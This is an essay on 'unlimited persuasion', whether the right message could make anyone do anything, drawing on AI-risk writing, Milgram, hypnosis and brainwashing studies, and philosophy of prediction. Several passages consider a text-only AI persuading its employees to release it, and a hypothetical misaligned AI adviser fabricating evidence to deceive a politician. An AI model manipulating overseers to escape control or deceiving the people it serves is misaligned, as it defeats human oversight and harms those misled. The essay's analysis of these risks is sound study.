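# Can any person be made to do anything by the right message? The question of unlimited persuasion in AI debates

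## What the question asks, and in which versions

Unlimited persuasion is the supposed ability to make any person do anything with the right message. The idea comes up mostly in writing about the risks of artificial intelligence. Some writers argue that a system far more intelligent than any human, if it fully understood how a person thinks, could find words to make that person do whatever it chose. Others think words don't have this power. The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is confident that no intelligence in the universe could compose ten words that would make him kill himself.

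The dispute matters most for an AI that can act only by talking. If its developers give it no robots, bank account or internet connection, and let it only exchange text with a few employees, it can affect the world only through what those employees decide to do. This restriction protects nobody if the right text can make an employee do anything, so its value as a safeguard depends on whether people can dependably refuse. The AI-box game simulates this situation by having one player try to talk another into releasing a pretend AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation, along with hacking and technology research, among the "superpowers" of an AI trying to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, he meant manipulation used to escape human control and win support, and he counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially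 exceeded that of the rest of civilisation combined.

### The omnipotence claim

The persuader is the agent, human or machine, that chooses the message. The target is the person whose action the persuader wants to bring about. A message is whatever reaches the target through an agreed channel, from one sentence to months of conversation. An action is something the target does, such as signing a form, opening a door or typing "yes".

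Changing someone's mind and getting them to act are separate outcomes, and either can happen without the other. One commenter's argument in a discussion of the post *My brush with superhuman persuasion* is that a persuader who only wants something done doesn't need to convince anyone that it is good, and can exploit secrets, fears and desires instead. Experimenters increasingly measure both belief and action. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had people rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model, then tested whether they would commit to an action in principle and whether they would put money behind it.

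The strongest version of the idea is the omnipotence claim: for every person and every action that person can perform, some message makes the action nearly certain. In symbols:

For every p and every a in A(p), there is an m in M such that P(a | p, m) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here p is a person, in whatever state they are in when they receive the message. A(p) is the set of actions open to that person, M is the set of messages the channel allows, and ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the message has to work at least 99 times in 100.

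The claim that the right message can make any person do anything covers refusing too, so it requires one message that makes the target open the door and another that makes the same target keep it shut that same afternoon. Messages that only push people further in the direction they already lean don't meet this requirement. A conversation that could produce either result would be useless for finding anything out, because it could lead the target to act on a false conclusion as reliably as on a true one.

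The order of "every" and "some" matters too. The persuader chooses m already knowing p and a, so the message may suit one person and nobody else. Reversing the order would require a single message that works on everybody, which is much harder to believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, argued against an extreme form of that reversed claim in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He reasoned that for any physical mind that assents on hearing an argument, someone could build a nearly identical one with a small extra part that turns the assent into a refusal. Whether an argument compels therefore depends on the mind that processes it. But Yudkowsky was writing about possible minds, most of which nobody will ever build, and the omnipotence claim is about people. He allowed that some argument might compel any neurologically intact human and gave his own argument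 from the AI-box game as the example, though he added in a footnote that he was joking.

A target's reachable set consists of every action that at least one allowed message would produce. The omnipotence claim is that everyone's reachable set contains every action they are able to take.

### Why counting messages proves nothing

One common reason for believing the claim is that there are so many possible messages. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor trevor1 wrote that "somewhere in languagespace" there should be a message of 50 to 200 words that would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important.

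With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are (10^4)^1000 = 10^4000 possible 1,000-word messages, nearly all of them gibberish. If the target can answer only yes or no, it seems that at least one of those messages should get a yes.

Having many possible messages doesn't guarantee that every answer can be produced by one of them. If there are two possible answers, one must come up for at least half of the messages, but it may come up for all of them. For example, if a person decides before opening the message to say no whatever it contains, their reachable set (the answers that some message can produce) contains only "no", even if messages can be a million words long.

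Whether a working message exists depends on the target, and the number of possible messages alone can't settle it. The intuition that one must exist assumes that each message has its own independent chance of getting a yes. If that chance were even one in 10^100, about 10^3900 messages would work, so the existence of at least one would be almost certain. But the same person reads every message, so the chances aren't independent. Whatever leads that person to reject one message, such as a promise, a rule at work, or a dislike of being told what to do, can lead them to reject the others.

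### From a message that exists to one that works

Even if the lottery picture were right, a persuader trying messages at random would need around 10^100 attempts to hit one that works, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A working message could therefore exist and still be too hard to find. One reply to trevor1 made this objection, arguing that a computer has finite time to search and must rely on an imperfect model of the person because its information and computing power are limited.

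That target model, the persuader's working picture of how the target will react, could make the search feasible. A commenter on the post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that a persuader who can simulate someone with high fidelity can try many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that work. The persuader then doesn't have to search 10^4000 strings blindly. The difficulty is making the simulation accurate enough, since a message that exploits a quirk of the simulation may have no effect on the person.

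The message also has to reach the person, who can prevent that by closing the laptop. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that frontier AI beat prepared and paid human experts, but cautioned that a highly persuasive AI may not be able to reach the people it is told to persuade. It notes that for digital content in general, exposure tends to vary far more than the effect of each exposure. The study's participants had signed up to chat, many of them for several sessions, and people who would never start such a conversation might respond differently.

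Even a message that reaches its target may have to work the first time, because a living person can't be reset. The target remembers a clumsy approach and may warn a colleague or stop replying, so the next message meets a different p from the one the persuader studied. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a version of this objection from a friend of its author, who says that people and societies adapt to new exploits, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next.

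Long contact makes the problem easier because the persuader gets feedback. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) that conversational systems carry a new kind of risk partly for this reason. Such a system can adjust to the user's replies in real time, and over a long exchange it can persuade someone in steps too small to notice. The "message" is then a plan for what to say next given each possible reply. The persuader still has to keep the target talking long enough for these adjustments to work.

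### Weaker claims that would still matter

Most people who worry about AI persuasion don't need the omnipotence claim. They need something weaker, and there are several ways to weaken it.

When the persuader can choose whom to persuade, "for every p" becomes "for some p". If a message works on only one person in 1,000 and goes to 10,000 people who react independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* bases its whole case on this freedom. An AI seeking power could back several human proxies and put more into those who make progress, much as ambitious people have taken over countries without winning over every citizen. The argument is good where many people would serve equally well, but much weaker where only two employees have the necessary access.

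In another version of the question, the persuader can choose the action. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has been right for months, including once when ignoring it cost the state $40 million. The AI now suggests that a longtime human aide is secretly undermining the politician, and supplies evidence, some of it fabricated. The author thinks a powerful AI could get most people to accept something that strange, but doubts that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3 or that it would ever need to.

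Some versions of the question loosen the requirements on channel, length and reliability all at once. In her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI researcher Beth Barnes described versions precise enough to test. In "highly competent persuasion", someone first warns the target that they are about to talk to an AI that can fake videos and may be lying. The target then talks to the AI's charismatic avatar for as long as they like. The AI succeeds if, with probability around 0.5, the target trusts it more than other sources for the next few days. In a more modest version, a person uses a companion bot for some months, after which, again with probability around 0.5, it influences their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. In another, a user comes to trust an assistant so much on questions they can check that they defer to it on questions they can't,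 and let it filter their news.

Barnes gave the first a 15% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could do long-range strategic planning, and the other two 30% each. She called the numbers "very made-up". A success rate of one half is far below 1 − ε. Her targets also end up trusting a source, which leaves open what they would do at its request, although a trusted source gets many more chances to ask.

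### Which influences count as a message

Some disagreements about superhuman persuasion (influence clearly stronger than that of the best human persuaders, though not necessarily unlimited) are about what the word "persuasion" covers. One side has in mind calm talk that ends in agreement, while the other also counts blackmail, bribery and lies.

El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into coercion, which works through irresistible incentives such as a threat of violence; exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances; and persuasion. Persuasion includes rational persuasion, which uses facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which plays on cognitive biases or misrepresents information. Deception is a special case of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes the target's awareness, saying that a manipulated person lacks full awareness or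 understanding of what was going on, while a rationally persuaded person authentically endorses the new belief. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

These distinctions matter a great deal for ethics but mostly not for the omnipotence claim, since an argument, a lie, a plea and a threat can all be sent as text, and all of them count. The one exception comes from El-Sayed and colleagues, who define persuasion as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. A message that all but guaranteed the action would arguably fall outside their definition.

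A message can contain a threat or an offer of payment, but the violence or money has to come from somewhere else. An AI without a bank account can offer a million pounds, but the offer's influence depends on whether the target believes the AI can pay.

Sensory effects are the best-documented example of a signal that bypasses judgement. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, regular flashing can make many neurons in the visual cortex fire in step, which sets off a seizure. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) describes a 1997 *Pokémon* episode on Japanese television that sent 685 children to hospital after large red and blue fields alternated at 12 hertz. Attackers have since used the effect on purpose, and a journalist named Eichenwald had a seizure after opening a Twitter message that contained a flashing image. British law treats such an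 image as a communication. Section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since 31 January 2024, makes it a crime to send one electronically with the intention of harming someone with epilepsy, with a maximum sentence of five years.

So an input through an ordinary screen can override a person's will by causing a seizure. This falls far short of the omnipotence claim, which is that the right message can make any person choose to do anything. Jordan and Vanderheiden give the usual estimate that one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, and a seizure is not a chosen action.

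### Levels of persuasive power

A ladder from the online debate sorts possible AI persuaders by strength:

1. Subhuman. The system can win people over to a well-supported idea it is explaining, but a reasonably good salesman does better in general.
2. Ordinary human. It does about as well as a friend who really wants something, or the best car salesman at the local dealership.
3. Charismatic leader. It matches the most persuasive people in history and can give someone entirely new goals, such as devoting their life to a cause.
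4. Hypnotic. Its effects are much stronger than those of the best human persuaders, though still bounded. It might get there by tailoring a charismatic leader's appeal to each of a great many people (4a), or by getting individuals to do some things they would never normally do, through means that look incomprehensible (4b).
5. Arbitrary behavioural control. It can make a person do anything the body is capable of, down to moving one arm an inch to the left.

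Only level 5 matches the omnipotence claim. The ladder also mixes power over each listener with scale, since level 4a could be a million copies of a level 3 persuader, with no extra power over any one listener.

OpenAI (2023) set out its own scale of persuasiveness in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for tracking catastrophic risks. A "low" model persuades about as well as a poor article, and a "medium" one about as well as a newspaper op-ed or a conversation with a typical stranger. A "high" model has the effect of a "country-wide change agent", and a "critical" one can convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. The critical level resembles the omnipotence claim but is weaker, because "almost" allows for some people who hold out and the definition doesn't require that the model can get people to do anything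 at all. Under the same rules, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The company later dropped persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns the risk instead to its guidelines for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

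## Earlier claims of total control over people, and how they were tested (1920s to 1970s)

The belief that words can control people is much older than AI. In the fifth century BC, the Greek orator Gorgias called speech a powerful ruler and compared its effect on the soul to the effect of drugs on the body. He argued that if someone had persuaded Helen to leave for Troy, she deserved no more blame than if they had carried her off by force.

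Some twentieth-century psychologists made claims almost as large on behalf of science, and others found ways to test control over people in the laboratory.

### Raising people to order

The American psychologist John Watson founded behaviourism, which studies what people and animals observably do and the conditions that lead them to do it. In *Behaviorism*, a book from the mid-1920s, he guaranteed that, given a dozen healthy infants and a world of his own design to raise them in, he could train any one of them, picked at random, to become a doctor, an artist, a beggar or a thief, regardless of talent or ancestry. He never got to do the experiment. Watson admitted that he was going beyond his facts, but said his opponents had been doing the same for thousands of years.

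Watson's guarantee resembles the omnipotence claim because it covers anyone and almost any outcome, but it depended on controlling everything around a child for years, starting before the child had any loyalties or habits. Someone who sends text to an adult has neither advantage. Raising a child to be a lawyer is also a much less specific goal than getting that lawyer to sign a particular form on a particular afternoon.

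B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist after Watson, worked out how to control specific actions. Animals repeat actions that bring a reward, so an experimenter can teach a pigeon to turn in a circle by rewarding a slight turn, then only larger and larger ones. Skinner called this shaping. It depends on feedback, so the experimenter has to see every movement and control the food. It needs hardly any target model, because the experimenter doesn't have to know what the pigeon is thinking.

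Skinner thought the same principles could redesign human society. In his 1948 novel *Walden Two*, Frazier, the founder of a planned community, boasts, "Give me the specifications, and I'll give you the man!" Time magazine described Frazier as Skinner's alter ego. Time summarized the message of Skinner's 1971 book *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* as that people can no longer risk freedom and must replace it with control over their conduct and culture. In a 1971 essay on chomsky.info, the linguist Noam Chomsky sharply distinguished these speculations from Skinner's experiments on conditioning. The experiments mostly used hungry animals in boxes, where the experimenter controlled the only food. They couldn't show how much control anyone would have over a person who can get food, money and company elsewhere.

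Skinner had debated the subject with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers in *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (1956), a symposium printed in the journal *Science*. Skinner argued that parents, teachers, employers and governments already control people, so anyone who refuses to use behavioural science leaves control to others. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, Rogers described psychology as becoming an "if-then" science, one that finds laws of the form "if these conditions exist, this behaviour will follow". He thought few people realised how far it had come.

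Carl Rogers replied to Skinner that somebody has to choose what the control is for, and that science can't make this choice. He also believed, from his work as a therapist, that the right conditions made clients more self-directing and less predictable. If so, knowing what influences people can also help make them harder to control. But the two men were mostly arguing about who should have this power and how they should use it, so their debate couldn't settle how much control over people was possible.

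### Snakes, acid and hypnosis

Hypnosis was easier to test, and closer to control by words, since a hypnotist works mainly by talking. In 1939 the psychologist L. W. Rowland asked four deeply hypnotised people to pick up a live rattlesnake, which sat behind glass they couldn't see. Three of them tried. He asked two hypnotised people to throw concentrated sulphuric acid in an assistant's face, and both did. For comparison, he asked 42 people to pick up the snake without hypnosis, and all but one were too frightened to go near it. In 1952 P. C. Young reported that seven of his eight hypnotised subjects carried out tasks that they refused when awake. These results seemed to show that hypnosis could make people do things they would otherwise never do.

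The comparison was flawed because Rowland had put strong pressure on his hypnotised subjects but not on the 42 visitors. Orne and Evans repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with better comparison groups (*Social control in the psychological experiment*, 1965).

Each subject first took a coin, a piece of chalk, a harmless lizard and a harmless snake out of a box. The hypnotist then asked for three things that looked dangerous. The first was to pick up a red-bellied black snake, one of Australia's more venomous species, but a glass screen had silently dropped in front of it. Next, the subject had to watch fuming nitric acid eat into a halfpenny for about a minute, then snatch the coin out with a bare hand and plunge the hand into soapy water. Finally, the subject had to throw the acid in an assistant's face, but the experimenters had secretly swapped it for a harmless liquid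 of the same colour.

Six of the subjects went into deep hypnosis easily. Another six had not responded to hypnosis in at least two long attempts, and Evans told them to pretend to be hypnotised and try to fool Orne, the hypnotist. Orne didn't know who was pretending, so he couldn't press one group harder than the other.

Five of the six hypnotised subjects did everything the experimenter asked. The sixth became upset at the sight of the harmless lizard and never reached the dangerous tasks. All six simulators tried to do everything.

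This changed what the earlier results meant. To show that hypnosis compels people, an experimenter has to find something that hypnotised people do and other people under the same pressure don't. The simulators reached for the snake without being hypnotised, so hypnosis wasn't needed to explain why the hypnotised people did. Both groups took instructions from a scientist in a university laboratory who plainly expected them to obey.

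The simulators had an unusual motive, since they were trying to fool an expert. Orne and Evans therefore tested six more people who were not asked to pretend and knew they were an ordinary waking comparison group. Five of the six carried out both acid tasks, though two of those five refused to handle the snake.

In interviews afterwards, nearly everyone who had complied said they had felt quite safe because they assumed that responsible scientists had taken precautions. Some thought that someone had removed the snake's venom, others thought that the assistant would duck, and one thought that the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. The subjects were doing something that looked terrible but that they believed, mostly correctly, would hurt nobody. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they would knowingly have blinded a man.

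The experimenter's manner also mattered a lot. He gave another six waking subjects the impression that he expected them to refuse, and only one did the acid tasks, although three still reached for the snake. Five of the hypnotised subjects came back the next day and were given the same requests while awake, by an experimenter who didn't seem to expect them to agree. They generally refused, though he persuaded two to reach for the snake and throw the acid, and a third to take out the coin. Faculty colleagues who were asked outside a formal experiment refused all three tasks, however hard they were pressed.

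Orne and Evans wrote that the experimenter "could virtually predetermine" the result by choosing which expectation to convey. This is the closest these experiments came to the two-way control that the omnipotence claim requires, but it isn't very close, because half of the people the experimenter expected to refuse still tried to pick up a venomous snake.

None of this proved that hypnosis can't compel anyone, as Orne and Evans said themselves. Orne (1972), in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, complained that both sides had made their positions impossible to refute. Believers could say that a subject who refused wasn't hypnotized deeply enough, and sceptics could say that a subject who complied had secretly wanted to. The omnipotence claim has the same problem, because whenever a message fails, a believer can say that a better one exists.

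Orne doubted that any laboratory could settle the matter, since subjects know that a researcher can't let anyone get hurt. After reviewing the experiments and legal cases, he thought that hypnosis gives the hypnotist no special control and is probably weaker than pressure from friends. He retold a story that the French psychologist Pierre Janet published in 1889. At a Paris hospital, a deeply hypnotised woman had stabbed people with rubber daggers and poisoned them with powdered sugar in front of judges. After the judges left, students suggested that she was alone and would undress, and she promptly woke up.

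### Milgram's shock machine

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, found that authority could get people to do things that distressed them badly. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men through a newspaper advertisement and letters, telling them it was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the teacher to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, going up one switch each time. The machine had 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts, but gave the learner no shocks. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he went silent.

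If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 continued to 450. Many of them sweated, trembled and stuttered as they did it.

Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would go to the end, which was far too low. Their error is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of confident statements about what people would never do, such as Bryan Caplan's about the ten words, though he was ruling out something far more extreme than flicking a switch in a laboratory.

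Milgram went on to run many variations. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results from his archive, and obedience ranged from almost everyone to almost no one:

| Variation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads out the questions while someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
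| Learner cries out from the next room (the usual baseline) | 25 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room and can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative of the participant | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
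| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

Across the 21 variations of Milgram's experiment that Haslam and colleagues analysed, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) went to 450 volts, the top of the scale. The analysis left out two variations in which obeying the experimenter meant stopping before that point, and all 40 participants in those obeyed. The experimenter thus had far more power to stop the shocks than to keep them going. If he could have made anyone do anything, he would have succeeded equally at both.

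Most of these variations changed who was in the room, how close they were, or who made the decision, while the arguments for continuing stayed much the same. Someone trying to persuade a participant to give the shocks would get further by removing two dissenting colleagues than by improving the wording.

Psychologists still disagree about what the 450-volt figure measures. *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites a historical account according to which Milgram repeatedly adjusted his procedure to get high rates of obedience. If that's right, the baseline shows how much obedience a skilled experimenter could get after searching for a setup that worked on people like these. Fifteen of the 40 participants still stopped before 450 volts.

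Some participants may have seen through the deception. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were hurting the learner gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. So the headline rate probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. But disbelief can't account for all the obedience. When Milgram asked his first 40 participants how painful the last shocks had been, their answers averaged 13.42 on a scale that went up to 14.

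Researchers also dispute whether "obedience" is the right word. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that participants continued because they identified with the scientific project and thought it worthwhile. Participants tended to go along when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them that they had no choice. On this reading, he was persuading people who already wanted to help, not commanding them. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, note that later studies haven't always found more obedience among people who identify more with the experimenter.

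Recordings of the sessions also give some reason to doubt that the volunteers were devoted to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 tapes, which checked whether participants followed the five steps of the memory test each time they gave a shock. Participants who went to 450 volts skipped or spoiled at least one step 48.4% of the time, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Those who eventually quit did so 30.6% of the time before they stopped. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter's silence about these lapses put participants under a kind of coercion. But the tapes can't show what anyone was thinking, and panic could produce the same mistakes.

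Laboratory studies have also found high compliance since the 1960s. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed in its author's earlier experiments on following orders, some of which involved real shocks to another person. A compliance rate of 96.7% is remarkable for orders of this kind, but it would not satisfy the omnipotence claim with ε set at 0.01. The sample also included only people who had volunteered for an experiment.

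### Prisoners in China and Korea

In the early 1950s Chinese communists ran programmes to change the political beliefs of prisoners, who, unlike laboratory subjects, could not go home after an hour or so. The prisoners were Western civilians in prison, some of them held for years, and thousands of American soldiers in camps in Korea. Western newspapers called this "brainwashing", and many readers took it to be a new science of mind control.

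The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American soldiers when the Chinese released them in 1953. According to the blog Global Dashboard, the captors first got a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, then to share it in a discussion group or on the radio. Schein found that only a few men avoided collaborating altogether. Most at some point did things that seemed trivial to them but that the Chinese could use.

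Collaboration was common, but very few soldiers changed sides. When the war ended, 21 of the several thousand American prisoners chose to stay with the Chinese, and most of them later left China.

The civilians had a harder time. Their captors typically put them in small cells with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own "reform" and demanded confessions day and night. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker studied American civilians who had gone through this and followed up with them three to five years later. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese in Hong Kong for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, and contacted many of the Westerners again some years after their release.

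The pressure was very good at producing confessions but less effective at changing beliefs. *Review Coercive Persuasion*, a research review in a CIA journal, says the setting made it very hard for a prisoner not to confess to something, and hard not to show some evidence of conversion if the situation demanded it. Many of the Westerners Lifton studied came out confused and frightened, and a few talked like converts, but when he found them again most had moved away from their captors' views. The clearest exception was a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, who still held to much of what he had learned in prison.

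Schein and colleagues attributed this to the people around the prisoner. In their account, the captors first broke down his confidence in his old view of himself, and he then picked up a new one from his cellmates. The new view needed other people's support to last, which it rarely got at home. They also argued in *Coercive Persuasion* that the search for a single technique behind "brainwashing", such as Pavlovian conditioning, had led to mistaken ideas about what the Chinese were doing.

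These groups were small, and Schein's sample wasn't representative. Prisoners who stayed loyal to their captors may also have been less willing to talk to an American researcher, and those who did talk had good reasons to play down how much they had changed. Even so, it's hard to imagine a persuader with more time or more control over someone's surroundings than these captors had. They could get almost anyone to sign a statement, but they rarely changed a prisoner's beliefs in a way that lasted after release.

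### Are people simply hard to persuade?

The words in all these studies were fairly ordinary, and people complied mostly for other reasons. Orne's subjects trusted scientists to keep them safe. Milgram's subjects had an authority figure in the room and usually couldn't see the learner. The Chinese captors decided when their prisoners slept, whom they saw and when they went home. An AI that can only send text starts with none of these advantages, and would have to earn trust or get someone with authority to act for it.

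The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason to doubt that words alone could have such power. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that evolution made people careful about whom and what they believe. If listeners had believed everything, speakers would have exploited them until listening was no longer worth it, and communication would have broken down. People therefore check what they hear against what they already think, look for reasons, and keep track of who is competent and who means them well. Mercier thinks this is why propaganda, advertising and political campaigns usually achieve much less than their makers hope.

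The philosopher Robin McKenna applies this to AI in a draft paper, *Sophistry on Steroids?* He suggests that persuasion may be so difficult by nature that better technology won't help very much, and that AI may never be much more persuasive than people. He adds that behaviour is a more complicated case than attitudes.

The Sydney experiment illustrates a good reply to Mercier. The students who put their hands in acid had, in effect, checked whether the scientists were competent and meant them well. They correctly concluded that they were safe, so they weren't gullible. But a dishonest experimenter with the same white coat and laboratory could have passed the same check. Orne had no doubt that someone unscrupulous could use a fake experiment to get people to harm themselves or others, though he classed this as ordinary trickery.

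This vigilance protects people from speakers who seem untrustworthy, but much less from one who has been reliable for months or can imitate someone who has. Small average effects from advertising don't rule out stronger persuasion either, because an advertisement can't answer questions or change its approach when a particular viewer looks doubtful. Mercier's argument still weakens the omnipotence claim, because a persuader who depends on trust can only ask for what the target would believe a trustworthy person might ask for, and that excludes a great many actions.

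## Would complete knowledge of a person be enough? (1960 to 2013)

The experimenters in these early studies knew very little about the people they were trying to influence. Milgram's experimenter had met each participant a few minutes earlier and used the same four phrases on all of them. These studies therefore don't show what a persuader could do if it knew everything about its target, down to the state of every brain cell. Such a persuader might be able to calculate the target's reaction to any message and pick one that works.

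In the 1960s philosophers began to argue about whether complete knowledge of a person would make that person's choices predictable. Most cared about free will and hardly mentioned persuasion. But their arguments matter here because people often assume that someone who can't be predicted can't be controlled.

### A prediction handed to the person it is about

In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), the British brain researcher Donald MacKay imagined a super-scientist who can see everything going on in a man's brain and calculate what will happen next. The scientist writes a description of the brain and shows it to the man. If the description is about the man's breathing, the scientist can make it accurate. Reading it may excite the man and change his breathing, but the scientist can calculate that effect beforehand and write something that will be true once the man has read it.

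MacKay thought a complete description of the man's brain could not stay accurate once the man believed it, because believing it would change the part of the brain that takes it in. The scientist can be right to believe the description as long as he keeps it to himself, but the man would be wrong to believe it. MacKay therefore called the choice "logically indeterminate" for the person making it.

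In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay gave the example of someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. If a scientist tells him that he is about to choose porridge, he gets another chance to make up his mind. Telling him that he is about to sneeze gives him no power to stop the sneeze. MacKay used this difference to distinguish voluntary actions from involuntary ones.

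The scientist could try to allow for the prediction's effect, as he did with breathing. Suppose he works out that the man will have porridge if he hears "you will have porridge" and believes it. Christopher Tinker, who defends MacKay in an article on biblical prophecy, explains why MacKay didn't count this as a refutation. MacKay considered a choice inevitable only if the man would be right to believe the prediction and wrong to disbelieve it, a test he repeated in *MacKay vs. Cramer* (1986). The adjusted prediction is correct only if the man believes it, so he wouldn't be wrong to disbelieve it.

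A persuader would want that adjusted prediction because it is a message that would lead the target to choose porridge. The persuader only needs the target to believe it, whether or not logic obliges him to. MacKay also accepted that if the brain is a deterministic system, an observer who knew everything that could affect it and kept quiet could forecast the choice accurately. The same observer could presumably forecast what the person would choose if someone remarked that the prunes looked mouldy.

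MacKay's argument is about what a person is logically bound to accept. It doesn't show that people are protected from influence, and MacKay didn't claim that it did. He opened his 1960 talk by warning that people were learning to manipulate one another, and he treated this as a moral problem, separate from whether the brain obeys physical laws.

### A person who wants to prove the predictor wrong

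The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices cannot be predicted even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret. He described a person who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference in value between the options, a motive he thought was common in "cards, business, love, and war".

Scriven's proof assumes that the contrarian knows what information the predictor has and has time to work out everything that follows from it. It then goes like this:

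1. Suppose the information implies that the contrarian will choose option *a*.
2. The contrarian works this out too, so he knows that the predictor expects *a*.
3. He is able to choose something else and wants to prove the predictor wrong, so he does.
4. The information therefore implied something false. Either it contained an error, or it never implied a particular choice.

The predictor doesn't have to announce the prediction, because the contrarian repeats the calculation himself. Scriven concluded that no amount of knowledge about a person would make all their behaviour predictable if they could have the same knowledge.

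That last condition makes the proof much less reassuring about AI. Scriven granted that a predictor with secret data or an unexplained skill can succeed, but "only so long as the mystery is continued". He advised such a predictor to save its secret until a lot was at stake, since acting on it would reveal it. A person facing a far more capable system usually couldn't repeat its calculations, so the proof wouldn't apply to them.

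Scriven suggested two defences. The contrarian can have his own observers study him and work out what the predictor expects, which another AI might do today. He can also pick at random from *n* options, with equal odds and in a way that nobody can foresee, so that the predictor is right only 1/*n* of the time.

### Can both sides finish calculating?

Scriven's proof also relies on the unstated premise that the predictor and the contrarian can both finish their calculations, as David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). The predictor must work out what the contrarian will calculate, but the contrarian is also working out what the predictor will calculate in order to defeat the prediction.

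A simple case shows why they might not. Suppose each needs to do one more step of calculation than the other. If the predictor can do 1,000 steps, the contrarian needs 1,001, but then the predictor needs 1,002, so no pair of numbers is enough for both. The predictor finishes and forecasts the choice correctly if it can do more steps, while a contrarian who can do more finds out whether there is a prediction and avoids it.

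Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any predictor there could be a contrarian too capable for it to predict, but they denied that Scriven had shown there could be a contrarian that no predictor could predict. They also considered giving the contrarian unlimited time, but then the predictor could have unlimited time too, and both might calculate forever.

The predictor's speed doesn't matter if it has to reveal its answer. Suppose it must write down 0 or 1 at noon, and the contrarian reads the number and picks the other one five minutes later. Whichever number the predictor writes will be wrong. Philosophers who later returned to the paradox therefore distinguished a predictor inside the situation from an observer outside it. If the predictor always writes 0 when it can't find a correct answer, the observer can foresee both the 0 and the contrarian's 1. The predictor may foresee this too,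 but if it wrote down 1, the contrarian would choose 0.

Izolda Takács draws a much stronger conclusion, that the paradox rules out an omniscient predictor even in the abstract and makes scientific determinism contradict itself. The example of the contrarian doesn't seem to support this, because he can deliberately do the opposite of a forecast only if he has seen it or worked it out.

### The contrarian is easy to control

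Scriven used turning his own head as an example. Someone predicts whether he will turn it left or right, and he does the opposite. If he always does this, no announced prediction about which way he will turn will come true, but anyone who wants him to turn right can make him do so by announcing "left".

| Person | Told "you will turn left" | Told "you will turn right" | What a persuader can reliably get |
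|---|---|---|---|
| Always does the opposite | Turns right | Turns left | Either |
| Always goes along with it | Turns left | Turns right | Either |
| Has firmly decided on left | Turns left | Turns left | Left only |
| Flips a coin and obeys it | Left or right | Left or right | Neither |

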